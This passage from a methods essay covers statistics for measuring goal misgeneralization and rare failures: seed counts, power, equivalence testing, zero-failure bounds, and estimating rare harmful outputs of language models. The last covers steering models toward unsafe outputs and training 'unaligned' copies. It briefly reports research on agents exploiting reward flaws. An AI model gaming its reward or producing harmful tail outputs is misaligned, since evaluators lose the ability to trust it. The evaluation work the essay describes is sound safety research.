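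Reporting an interval does not correct this. Resampling the 20 runs gives a 95% bootstrap interval of 9 to 10 for the IQM, compared with 7 to 10 for the mean. The IQM interval is narrower because the IQM excludes most of the variation that matters here.

The table shows what happens as more of the 20 agents misgeneralize.

| Agents scoring 0 | Mean | IQM | Mean of the lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
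| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention that lowered the share of agents that misgeneralize from 25% to zero would leave the IQM unchanged. One that lowered it from 75% to 25% would raise the IQM from 0 to 10, the same score as if no agents misgeneralized. Pooling several environments can also hide a failure in one of them. If every agent scored 10 in three mazes and 0 in a fourth, the IQM would still be 10.

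*SUN* (2026), a study of how agents explore, reports that one version of its method collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. That version ranked second by IQM but fifth by median, and the paper explains that the IQM trims those seeds.

Some research on unwanted behavior also follows this practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a way to stop agents from exploiting flaws in their reward. The researchers trained with nine seeds, discarded the two best and two worst, and averaged the other five. They chose this interquartile mean (IQM) because returns were heavy-tailed or fell into two clusters in several settings. Two clusters are a good reason to distrust a mean, but a procedure that works on some seeds and fails on others also produces them. If two of the nine agents had still been exploiting the reward, the reported average would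 have excluded them.

Patterson and colleagues discussed the IQM with its proponents, who defended it by saying they had designed it for collections of environments, not single ones. Some Atari games, such as Pong, are nearly trivial, and others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are nearly impossible without prior knowledge. Both kinds distort an average, so leaving them out gives a fairer comparison of typical performance. On a single environment, the discarded scores come from failed agents. Patterson and colleagues saw DQN agents that flew off into space in a lunar landing game, and others that learned to jump off a cliff every time. They argue that dropping such agents ignores the algorithm's shortcomings.

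Agarwal and colleagues write that no single metric is sufficient, and they recommend performance profiles alongside the IQM. For the 20 agents above, the profile is 0.85 at every score from 0 to just below 10, which shows that 15% of runs failed. They also suggest the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, which is 4 in this example.

This answers the criticism of the original advice, but the criticism still applies to reports that use only the IQM and its interval. Reporting the plain mean doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it hides how the failures are spread among the agents.

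### Uncertainty about an average and spread between runs

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers often present uncertainty about an average as if it described the spread between runs. A standard error shrinks as an experimenter adds runs, so a thin band around a learning curve may mean only that they trained many agents.

Researchers trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. Many of the others were lopsided or had two peaks.

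The standard deviation does describe spread, but it can still miss failures. On a task in which the agent swings up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed, and the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach them. A short calculation shows why. If a share f of runs score 0 and the rest score 1, the mean is 1 − f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The lower edge of the band is above 0 whenever

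1 − f > √(f(1 − f))

which simplifies to f < ½. The band therefore misses the failed runs whenever they are a minority. With three failures among 20 agents scored from 0 to 10, it extends from about 4.8 to 12.2, which excludes every failed agent and includes scores that no agent could achieve.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, as a percentage of the range of possible scores. In the example with three failures, this is 100%. The measure would still miss a failure that occurs in fewer than one run in 20, and they acknowledge that it works less well with few runs.

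Low spread can also mislead on its own, because agents that all fail are very consistent. When Tanaka and Mahmood compared four algorithms on 48 tasks, they left 27 tasks out of the main comparison of spread because at least one algorithm failed even in its better runs. When they tested whether a change to the network made PPO more consistent, they reported the changes in both spread and median score. Studies of goal misgeneralization need the same precaution, because an intervention that made every agent run past the coin would reduce run-to-run variance to zero.

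### What to report

The most useful thing a group can publish is the result of every run. A row of 20 dots, one for each agent, takes up little space and shows whether an intervention helped all the agents a little or most of them completely. Tanaka and Mahmood plot all 100 learning curves for a task and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With five runs, a group can draw all five curves. An average curve can follow a path that no agent took. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, 1,000 DQN agents had a mean return of about −425 on one task, but most scored near −450 and some near −250.

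The misgeneralizing share should come with an interval that treats each run as one observation. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) offers a model. The researchers trained each variant of their agent with 50 seeds and gave a 95% Wilson interval for the probability that a new seed would succeed in most test episodes. When all 50 seeds succeeded, the interval was 92.9% to 100%. The formula for an observed share p in n runs is

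[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Unlike the familiar p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), it never extends below 0 or above 1, which matters for small samples and small shares. For three misgeneralizing agents out of 20, it gives about 5% to 36%. That interval is wide, but it addresses the risk that the next run goes wrong, as an IQM of 10 does not. The group should also state the cut-off at which it counts an agent as pursuing the proxy goal, and choose it before seeing the results.

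An agent's skill and its goal need separate scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on altered Atari games and reported the drop in score as an interquartile mean (IQM) over three trained agents. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels toward the agent. Agents trained on the normal game tend to track the opponent instead of the ball, and their scores fall in this version.

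Because a lower score could simply reflect a harder game, Blüml and colleagues used mostly simplified versions and had 128 people play some of the games to check that humans could adapt. Their results are good evidence that the agents rely on shortcuts, but they do not establish that the agents pursue a different goal. A Pong agent that has lost its cue may still be trying to return the ball but no longer be able to. It is also impossible to tell from a drop in score how many of three agents failed.

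In the CoinRun example, the three agents that scored 0 might not all have run past the coin. If two reached the end of the level without it and one kept falling into lava, then 2 of the 20 agents misgeneralized, a share with an interval of about 3% to 30%, and one lost its skill. An intervention could lower the share that misgeneralizes just by making more agents incompetent, so the group should report both counts out of all the agents it trained.

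## How many training runs a claimed reduction needs

If 3 of 20 training runs produce a misgeneralizing agent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 5% to 36%, because 20 yes-or-no results are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Before training anything, a group can calculate how many runs would give it a good chance of detecting a reduction of a given size. It may need seven runs per arm or more than a hundred, depending on the claimed reduction.

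### Statistical power

An experiment can find a difference between two training methods when none exists, or miss a real one. Researchers usually limit false alarms by calling a result significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability of a significant result when the true effect has a stated size, so higher power means fewer misses. The usual target is 80%.

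Suppose a group trains n agents with an intervention and n without it, and gives each agent one score. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores among agents trained by the same procedure, including chance variation from the test episodes, and let Δ be the true difference in average score between the two procedures.

1. The standard error of the observed difference is σ√(2/n).
2. The result is significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
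3. The observed difference varies around Δ. It clears that threshold in 80% of experiments if Δ is another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all.
4. Setting Δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 16(σ/Δ)²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, applies the formula to a measured run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.05. Detecting an improvement of five percentage points then takes 16 runs per arm, three points takes 44, and two points takes 99. Many published improvements are about two points, but almost no studies train a hundred runs.

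If the variances estimated from the ten hypothetical agents were exact, that group would have needed about 14 runs per arm to detect its difference of 0.22. With five runs per arm, it had roughly a one in four chance of getting a significant result.

Detecting a gap reliably takes more seeds than estimating it to within a margin of the same size. In Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of agents with and without memory, 21 seeds were enough for an interval of ±5 points, but detecting a true gap of 5 points with 80% power takes 43. With only 21 seeds, the observed gap would be smaller than 5 points half the time, and the interval would then include zero. Testing each agent three times instead of once reduces the number of seeds needed only from 43 to 36, because most of the variance comes from real differences between seeds.

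### From 90% to 10%, and from 30% to 15%

When the claim is about the misgeneralizing share, each run contributes a yes or a no, and a yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The formula becomes

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop from 30% to 15% takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1275)/0.0225, or about 118 runs per arm. Training 236 full CoinRun agents would take almost ten months on one GPU. In the small maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, the same number of runs would take less than a week.

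Detecting a drop in the average rate of proxy-seeking can take far fewer training runs than detecting a drop in the share of bad agents. If every agent sometimes ran past the coin, and the average rate fell from 30% to 15% with a standard deviation of 10 points between agents, about seven runs per arm would be enough. The figure of 118 applies when each agent either always or never pursues the proxy goal, which gives the largest possible variation between agents for a given average rate.

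For a drop from 90% to 10%, the formula gives 2.2, which rounds up to three runs per arm. That is too few, because an exact test with three runs per arm cannot reach the 5% level. The formula underestimates the number because it treats the average of the results as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for three yes-or-no outcomes.

### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

The two-sided p-value of an exact permutation test, like the one on the ten hypothetical agents, is the share of ways to assign the labels "treated" and "control" that give a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Even if every treated agent misgeneralizes less than every control agent, swapping all the labels gives an equally large difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With five runs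 per arm, it is 2/252, or about 0.008.

The table also shows the power of Fisher's exact test, the version of the permutation test for yes-or-no results, at the 5% level.

| Runs per arm | Ways to assign labels | Smallest two-sided p-value | Power, 90% to 10% | Power, 30% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 74% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 66% | 0.4% |
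| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 | 84% | 1.1% |

Six runs per arm do slightly worse than five because the p-value can take only certain values. Five bad controls against one bad treated agent is just significant with five runs per arm (p = 0.048), but not with six.

Seven runs per arm are enough to detect the large effect. For the modest one, a study of this size is close to useless, and a significant result would be misleading. With five runs per arm, the observed shares must differ by at least 80 percentage points to reach significance, so any significant reduction would be at least five times the true 15 points.

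Low power also raises the proportion of significant results that are false alarms. Suppose half of the interventions researchers test are effective. If every experiment has 80% power, about 6% of the significant results are false alarms, compared with a third at 10% power. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which, under sensible assumptions, a result with a p-value of 0.05 is a false alarm up to 26% of the time.

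Shuffling the labels at random 10,000 times does not remove the limit, because there are still only 20 distinct arrangements. When few arrangements exist, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* sensibly uses the permutation test only to support an effect that has already exceeded a size threshold fixed in advance.

Pairing the runs raises the smallest p-value a permutation test can give. If each treated agent has a matching control, the test can only flip the sign of each pair's difference, so the smallest two-sided p-value from n pairs is 2/2ⁿ. That is 0.25 for three pairs and 0.06 for five, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six pairs.

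A test that can reach significance may still have low power. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, compared two systems on eight cases, where the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. An early draft presented this figure as a statement about power, and the final version corrects the mistake after a reviewer objected. If all eight cases have a winner, only a score of 8 to 0 is significant, since 7 to 1 gives p = 0.07. A system that wins any given case with probability 0.9 would win all eight only 43% of the time. The paper therefore concludes that its design could not have detected an effect, not that there was none.

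A one-sided test with three runs per arm can just reach a p-value of 0.05, since it counts only arrangements that favor the intervention. A one-sided test is defensible if the group chooses it in advance and would treat a harmful intervention the same as a useless one. A group that chooses the direction after seeing the results doubles its false positive rate.

### Three seeds in a 2026 study

In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate movements, such as paths through a maze. Each path looks plausible, but the paths as a group have the wrong mix of lengths or energies, which is a different failure from goal misgeneralization. The researchers measured this mismatch as the fraction of probability that would have to move to restore the intended mix, and tested a remedy that changes the coordinates in which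 the model sees its data.

One paper reports results from three training seeds. On one synthetic task, the tent map, the drift was 0.186, 0.193 and 0.204 without the remedy and 0.026, 0.021 and 0.036 with it. A one-sided paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.001. An exact test on the same three pairs could not have given a p-value below 0.125, so the smaller value depends on the paper's stated assumption that differences between seeds are approximately normal. Three differences are too few to check that assumption.

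The result is still convincing without the p-value, because the smallest drift without the remedy is five times the largest drift with it, and a separate repetition of the baseline across seeds gave 0.185 ± 0.003. On another task, the logistic map, the baseline drift varied much more, from 0.097 to 0.155, and the p-value of 0.019 depends more on the assumption of normality. On a simple sine-wave task, the p-value was 0.118. The baseline model had barely drifted there, so the remedy could have had only a small benefit, which three seeds could not have shown.

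### Two identical algorithms, and two different ones

*How Many Random Seeds?*, by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, is the standard treatment of these questions for reinforcement learning. Its opening example takes two sets of five seeds from the same program, which controls a simulated running robot, and compares them as if they came from different algorithms. The two sets differed with a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference also excluded zero.

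One study estimated the false positive rate by repeatedly drawing two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and counting how often a test gave a significant difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap's rate was about 10% instead of the intended 5%, and the rate for Welch's t-test was somewhat above 5%. The study recommends using Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 0.05 and avoiding bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs.

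In a second example, a test with five seeds missed a difference that showed up with ten. Two variants of the algorithm with different exploration methods had average scores of 3,523 and 4,905 over five seeds each, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. The researchers calculated that, if the true difference was the observed 1,382, a one-sided test would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. When they ran ten seeds, the p-value fell to 0.0037. A two-sided test would have needed about 12 seeds for 80% power.

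The plan worked, but its target effect came from the same five runs that had suggested a difference. If those runs had overstated the difference by chance, the calculation would have produced too few runs. Planning for the smallest reduction that would matter is safer.

### Claims that nothing is left, or nothing lost

Reports of a successful intervention often also claim that the agents lost no skill, and some claim that the goal misgeneralization is gone. Both are claims that two quantities are nearly equal, which a nonsignificant difference cannot establish.

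Suppose five control agents finish 80% of levels on average and five treated agents finish 75%, with a standard deviation of 8 points in each group. The p-value is about 0.35, so the researchers could truthfully report no significant loss of skill, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 14. The fewer agents researchers train, the more likely they are to find no significant loss, even when the loss is large.

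Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Knopov and Shvai set out a version for training runs:

1. Before the experiment, choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would change a practical decision.
2. Test whether the data rule out a treated average that is lower than the control average by δ or more.
3. Test whether they rule out a treated average that is higher by δ or more.
4. Declare the procedures equivalent only if both one-sided tests succeed at the 5% level.

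This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. If the true difference is exactly zero, 80% power takes about

n ≈ 17(σ/δ)²

runs per arm, slightly more when n is small. With a standard deviation of 8 points and a margin of 5, that is about 44 runs per arm. A group that cares only about losing skill, and would welcome a gain, needs only the test in step 2, which takes about 32.

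Knopov and Shvai applied the method to two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The scores, which measured how well the model separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, averaged 0.7022 and 0.7079. The difference was well inside the margin of 0.01, but its 90% interval, −0.032 to 0.043, extended far beyond the margin. In simulations of identical methods with the variance of those runs, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% would take 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0056, because a true difference close to the margin is hard to distinguish from one beyond it.

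The number of runs needed depends heavily on the margin. Doubling the margin to 0.02 reduces the number to five, and halving it to 0.005 raises the number to 45. On one language task where scores varied widely between seeds, a margin of one percentage point would take 636 runs per method, and a margin of five points would take 27. On such a task, a claim of "no loss" is practical only with a margin about as large as the spread between runs.

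A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible. For 25 matched pairs of language models trained at two learning rates, accuracy on another task differed by 0.84 points, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.01. The whole interval is above zero but within a margin of two points.

A claim that the problem is gone needs a definition of "gone". One natural definition is that the treated agents' average return falls within a stated margin of the return of an agent trained only on distinguishing levels, a baseline that Abdel Sadek and colleagues included. But an equivalence test compares averages, and five runs per method will often miss a rare outright failure. Knopov and Shvai warn that the test can then find the agents equivalent far more than 5% of the time when their true averages differ by the margin or more.

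### Pilot runs

Every formula above needs σ, which research groups seldom know. They usually estimate it from a few pilot runs before the main experiment.

Small pilot studies tend to underestimate the number of training runs needed. Most variance estimates from a few runs fall below the true value, while a few fall far above it. Colas and colleagues show that an estimate of the standard deviation from five runs can easily be 40% too low. A group planning to detect an effect of 0.9 standard deviations would then choose seven runs per arm when it needed 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the sample-size calculation gives. This advice is hard to follow because most studies of goal misgeneralization train fewer than 20 runs in total for one setting.

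Knopov and Shvai tested a procedure that takes less compute, using a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, put its variance into the formula, drew the number of new runs it gave, and repeated this 5,000 times. The two methods were identical, so every experiment should have had an 80% chance of certifying equivalence. The actual rates were 66% and 60% at two margins, and about two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs.

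Replacing the pilot's variance with its upper 80% confidence bound, a more cautious estimate, nearly fixed this. With five runs per method, that means multiplying the variance by about 1.7. The rates rose to 80% and 78%, and the average number of runs rose from 34 to 50 at the wider margin and from 77 to 121 at the narrower one. The pilot runs should stay out of the final test unless the group uses a method designed to reuse them.

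### Lowering the cost

Using a smaller environment increases the number of runs a group can do more than any statistical technique. Patterson and colleagues recommend starting with a diagnostic environment, a simple one that isolates the problem an algorithm is meant to solve, and asking questions that fit the available computing time. The 40-minute maze is an example. The resulting claim is narrower, since a reduction in a 5-by-5 maze may not carry over to CoinRun. A group could still estimate the share of agents that misgeneralize in the small environment, then train a few agents in the larger one to check that the effect has the same direction and a similar size.

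Patterson and colleagues suggest giving the agent and the environment separate seeds, so that a treated agent and its control start under the same conditions. If each score has variance σ² and the pair's scores have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A strong positive correlation therefore greatly reduces the number of runs needed, while a negative one increases it. In two comparisons by Knopov and Shvai, the correlations between same-seed models were −0.23 and −0.44. Planning for matched pairs would have taken 18 and 14 pairs, compared with 14 and 10 runs per method without matching.

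Sequential designs let a group stop early when the effect is large, and they save the most runs when it is largest. The group trains a batch of agents in each arm, tests, and trains another batch only if the result is still unclear. Testing at the ordinary 5% level after every batch is not valid, because each test adds a chance of a false positive. With five tests, the overall false positive rate is about 14%. *AdaStop* (2023), a method for comparing two or more reinforcement learning agents, sets a threshold for each test to control the overall rate. It uses permutations, so it does not assume normal scores. A null result still requires the full number of runs, and no permutation-based design can stop after a first batch of three runs per arm at the two-sided 5% level.

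Some groups will still be able to do only three or five runs. They can report the interval, however wide, along with every run's score, so that other groups can add their own runs, which a bare report of "no significant difference" doesn't allow. The multiplier from Student's t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, so the 95% interval for one arm's average is about ±2.5 standard deviations with three runs and ±0.7 with ten. In *CRAX*, the competing methods' intervals with three seeds overlapped for most of training and did not establish how the methods ranked. Its main results use ten seeds, which narrowed the interval to about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

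### When a few runs are enough

Researchers who train only three agents often argue that their effect is too large to need more, and they are sometimes right. Suppose 95% of standard CoinRun agents run past the coin, and three agents trained with an intervention all collect it almost every time. If the intervention had no effect, this would happen in about one of every 8,000 sets of three runs. This calculation can provide strong evidence when the permutation test with three runs per arm cannot, because it uses earlier studies' results for the controls.

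The argument depends on the earlier controls being comparable. Henderson and colleagues showed that two sets of five runs of the same algorithm can look very different, and a change in code or training length could also alter the controls' failure rate. Researchers who rely on outside controls should train at least a few of their own to confirm that they fail as expected.

The effect also has to be large compared with the spread between runs, and without other evidence, three runs give a poor estimate of that spread. In the tent-map experiment, the remedy reduced drift by about 0.17, while repeated baselines differed by a few thousandths. Three runs of intervention B in the first section's table could easily have scored 1%, 2% and 0%, which would look just as convincing. A procedure that fails half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three runs.

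## What zero observed failures can show about rare ones

Three runs without a failure are weak evidence that an intervention always works, but they are still evidence, because a procedure that often failed would probably have failed at least once. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed. That limit applies only to the unit counted, which may be episodes or training runs.

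### Rare episodes and rare runs

Suppose every agent from one training procedure runs past the coin in one level out of 500. Another procedure produces a perfect agent 499 times out of 500, and otherwise an agent that runs past the coin in every level. Averaged over all the agents each could produce, both procedures have a failure rate of 0.2% of episodes.

If a group trained ten agents with each procedure and tested each agent on 1,000 distinguishing levels, it would see about 20 failures with the first procedure and have a 98% chance of seeing none with the second.

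### The limit after a clean record

Call each episode, or each training run, a trial, and let p be the chance that a trial fails. If the trials are independent, n of them in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A procedure with a higher failure rate than this would produce a clean record less than one time in 20.

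Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If each trial is a training run, most experiments on goal misgeneralization fall in the top rows. Even if all eight agents in one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' settings had gone for the cheese every time, the share of runs that misgeneralize could still be as high as 31%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and bringing it below 1% takes 299. Training 299 full CoinRun agents would take one graphics processor about a year.

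The bottom row is typical of tests of a single agent. An agent that collects the coin in all of 1,000 random distinguishing levels probably fails in less than 0.3% of such levels. A group with ten agents like this can say that fewer than 26% of training runs produce an agent that would fail the test. Pooling the results and applying the rule of three to 10,000 clean episodes would give a limit of 0.03% on the average failure rate, but if one agent in 500 always fails, the true average is nearly seven times that.

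Some papers use a two-sided interval, which gives a higher limit for the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the limit after 20 trials without a failure is then 17% instead of 14%.

When a test finds no failures, the lower limit on the failure rate is always zero, so the data cannot show whether failures are impossible or merely rare. Nazeri and colleagues had this problem when they sampled a language model's answers to one prompt. They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0 (temperature sets how random the model's word choices are). A result of zero failures therefore applies only to the conditions tested.

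### One agent in 512

Agent-439, the only one of 512 agents to prefer a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable, gives an observed rate of about 0.2%. The exact 95% interval for the true rate has two ends:

- The lower end is the rate at which 512 runs would produce at least one such agent only 2.5% of the time, about 0.005%.
- The upper end is the rate at which 512 runs would produce no more than one such agent only 2.5% of the time, about 1.1%.

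The behavior could therefore turn up once in 20,000 runs or once in about 90.

If the true rate is one in 512, ten runs miss the behavior 98% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 1,500 runs. Those runs would take six weeks of computing in the small maze and more than five years with full CoinRun agents. Across the interval for the true rate, the number of runs needed ranges from about 280 to about 60,000.

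Even the observed rate is probably too high, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek singled out this behavior only after it had appeared. Suppose the procedure could produce ten odd behaviors, each in one run out of 5,120. A batch of 512 runs would then contain about one odd agent on average, and whichever behavior it showed would seem to have a rate of one in 512, ten times its true rate. Another 512 runs might well produce a different oddity and no agent like Agent-439.

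### Two tenfold reductions

Cutting the share of runs that misgeneralize from 60% to 6% and cutting it from 2% to 0.2% are both tenfold reductions. With Fisher's exact test and 80% power, detecting the first takes 13 runs per arm, while detecting the second takes about 550.

Rare failures require many more runs because nearly all the evidence comes from the failures. Thirteen control runs at a 60% failure rate produce about eight bad agents, while thirteen at 2% usually produce none. If an intervention does nothing and both arms are large, each bad agent is equally likely to come from either arm. Five bad agents would all come from the control arm one time in 32, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. A significant result therefore requires at least six bad controls and no bad treated agents. At a rate of 2%, getting six bad controls takes 300 control runs on average, and a single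 bad agent in the treated arm raises the requirement to eight bad controls.

Even with a hundred runs per arm, two bad controls and no bad treated agents would give a p-value of about 0.5.

A group could save runs if earlier work had established the control rate precisely. To rule out a treated rate of 2% or more, it would need 149 runs with the intervention, all without a failure. If the true rate were 0.2%, it would get that result about three quarters of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, it would need about 1,500 runs without a failure, and an intervention whose true rate was exactly 0.2% would pass only 5% of the time.

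These sample sizes are small when the unit is an episode. Comparing two particular agents that fail in 2% and 0.2% of levels takes about 550 levels per agent, fewer than most research groups already use.

### Testing hard cases more often

The problem of rare episodes occurs on a larger scale with language models. A model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million will produce about one harmful answer a day. Much of the recent work on estimating small probabilities therefore concerns these models.

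Plain sampling needs many samples to measure rare failures because the estimate's relative error depends on the number of failures seen. With k failures, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, or about 50% after four failures and 10% after a hundred. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, studied how often models reproduce passages from their training data. They calculate that about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing an event with a probability of 1% at least once, but that a reliable estimate of a 0.1% probability takes around 100,000 samples.

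One remedy is to test hard cases more often than they naturally occur and then correct for it, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of levels where the coin is behind its starting point, these make up 1% of all levels, and the agent never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 randomly chosen levels would produce about one failure. If half of the 1,000 levels had the coin behind the start, there would be about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because the test includes such levels 50 times as often as they naturally occur. The estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 0.1%, but with far less random error.

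In general, if p(x) is the natural probability of a case and q(x) the probability with which the experimenter samples it, the estimate from k cases is

(1/k) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] · h(x_i)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The method is unreliable when failures occur in kinds of level that the experimenter did not oversample. If the agent in the example also failed in a single ordinary level, that failure would have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or about 2, and would triple the estimate to 0.3%. If the agent failed very rarely in ordinary levels and the sample contained no such failure, the estimate would be too low, and the error would not be detectable from the data.

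Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To make this version, they average the model's internal activity over unsafe examples, subtract the average over safe ones, and add the difference back while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more common, and weighting the samples corrects for the increase. The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

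Their results also show that a single harmless answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 such requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights instead, training a copy to produce the rare event without drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the gain over plain sampling averaged more than 800-fold, even after accounting for the training of the copy. With 128 samples each, estimates for events rarer than one in ten million still had an average error of 1.2 orders of magnitude at the 95th percentile,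 a factor of about 16. Pushing the copy too hard toward the event can also make it repeat a few easily found failures and miss the others.

A search can also give a lower limit free of sampling error. A language model assigns an exact probability to every text it might write, so the combined probability of the harmful texts found so far can never exceed that of all harmful texts. Nazeri and colleagues use this to get useful lower limits where ordinary sampling gives zero. Cooper and colleagues' search took about as much computing as 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, while 20 ordinary samples found nothing. Neither search provides the upper limit that a claim of safety needs.

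### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

A very rare event is easier to estimate as a series of fairly common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure how often random prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. Their procedure works roughly like this:

1. Generate a set of random prompts and score how extreme each answer is.
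2. Find the score that, say, the top tenth of the answers reach, and keep the prompts behind those answers.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, keeping a change only if the answer still reaches that score, until the set is full again.
4. Repeat with the new set until some answers reach the target score.
5. Multiply the proportions that passed at each stage.

Three stages of 10% and a final stage of 20% give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The method needs only the model's answers, so it worked on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

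The resulting rates depend on how Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts. They used a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of words, and changing that model changed the rates substantially. They therefore present the rates as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

The method also needs a score that rises as a failure approaches. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would write a toxic one, by copying promising half-written stories and dropping others. In one test, where the true rate was about one in 80,000, the best way of choosing stories was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Scoring the toxicity of the unfinished story made the method less efficient than plain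 sampling, because a story can look harmless until late on. When stories were chosen at random, the estimate was zero 91% of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased whatever the guide, even though it is usually zero. The occasional nonzero estimates are far too high, so the average over many repetitions approaches the true probability. A group that ran the method only once would probably have concluded that toxic stories never occur.

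An experimenter could use splitting to test a maze agent by scoring how far it misses the cheese and making small random edits to the maze. If the agent heads for the corner whenever one particular wall is missing, there might be no sign of this in its scores on other mazes, and splitting would then do no better than ordinary testing.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

The third approach uses the worst results in a small test to predict the worst result in a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each query, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest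 scores and extend it to queries rarer than any in the test.

One method used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

Forecasts based on ten queries vary with the test set, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A CoinRun test of a thousand levels might include none with the coin on a high ledge behind the start. If the agent fails on such levels, a line fitted to the other levels won't predict those failures.

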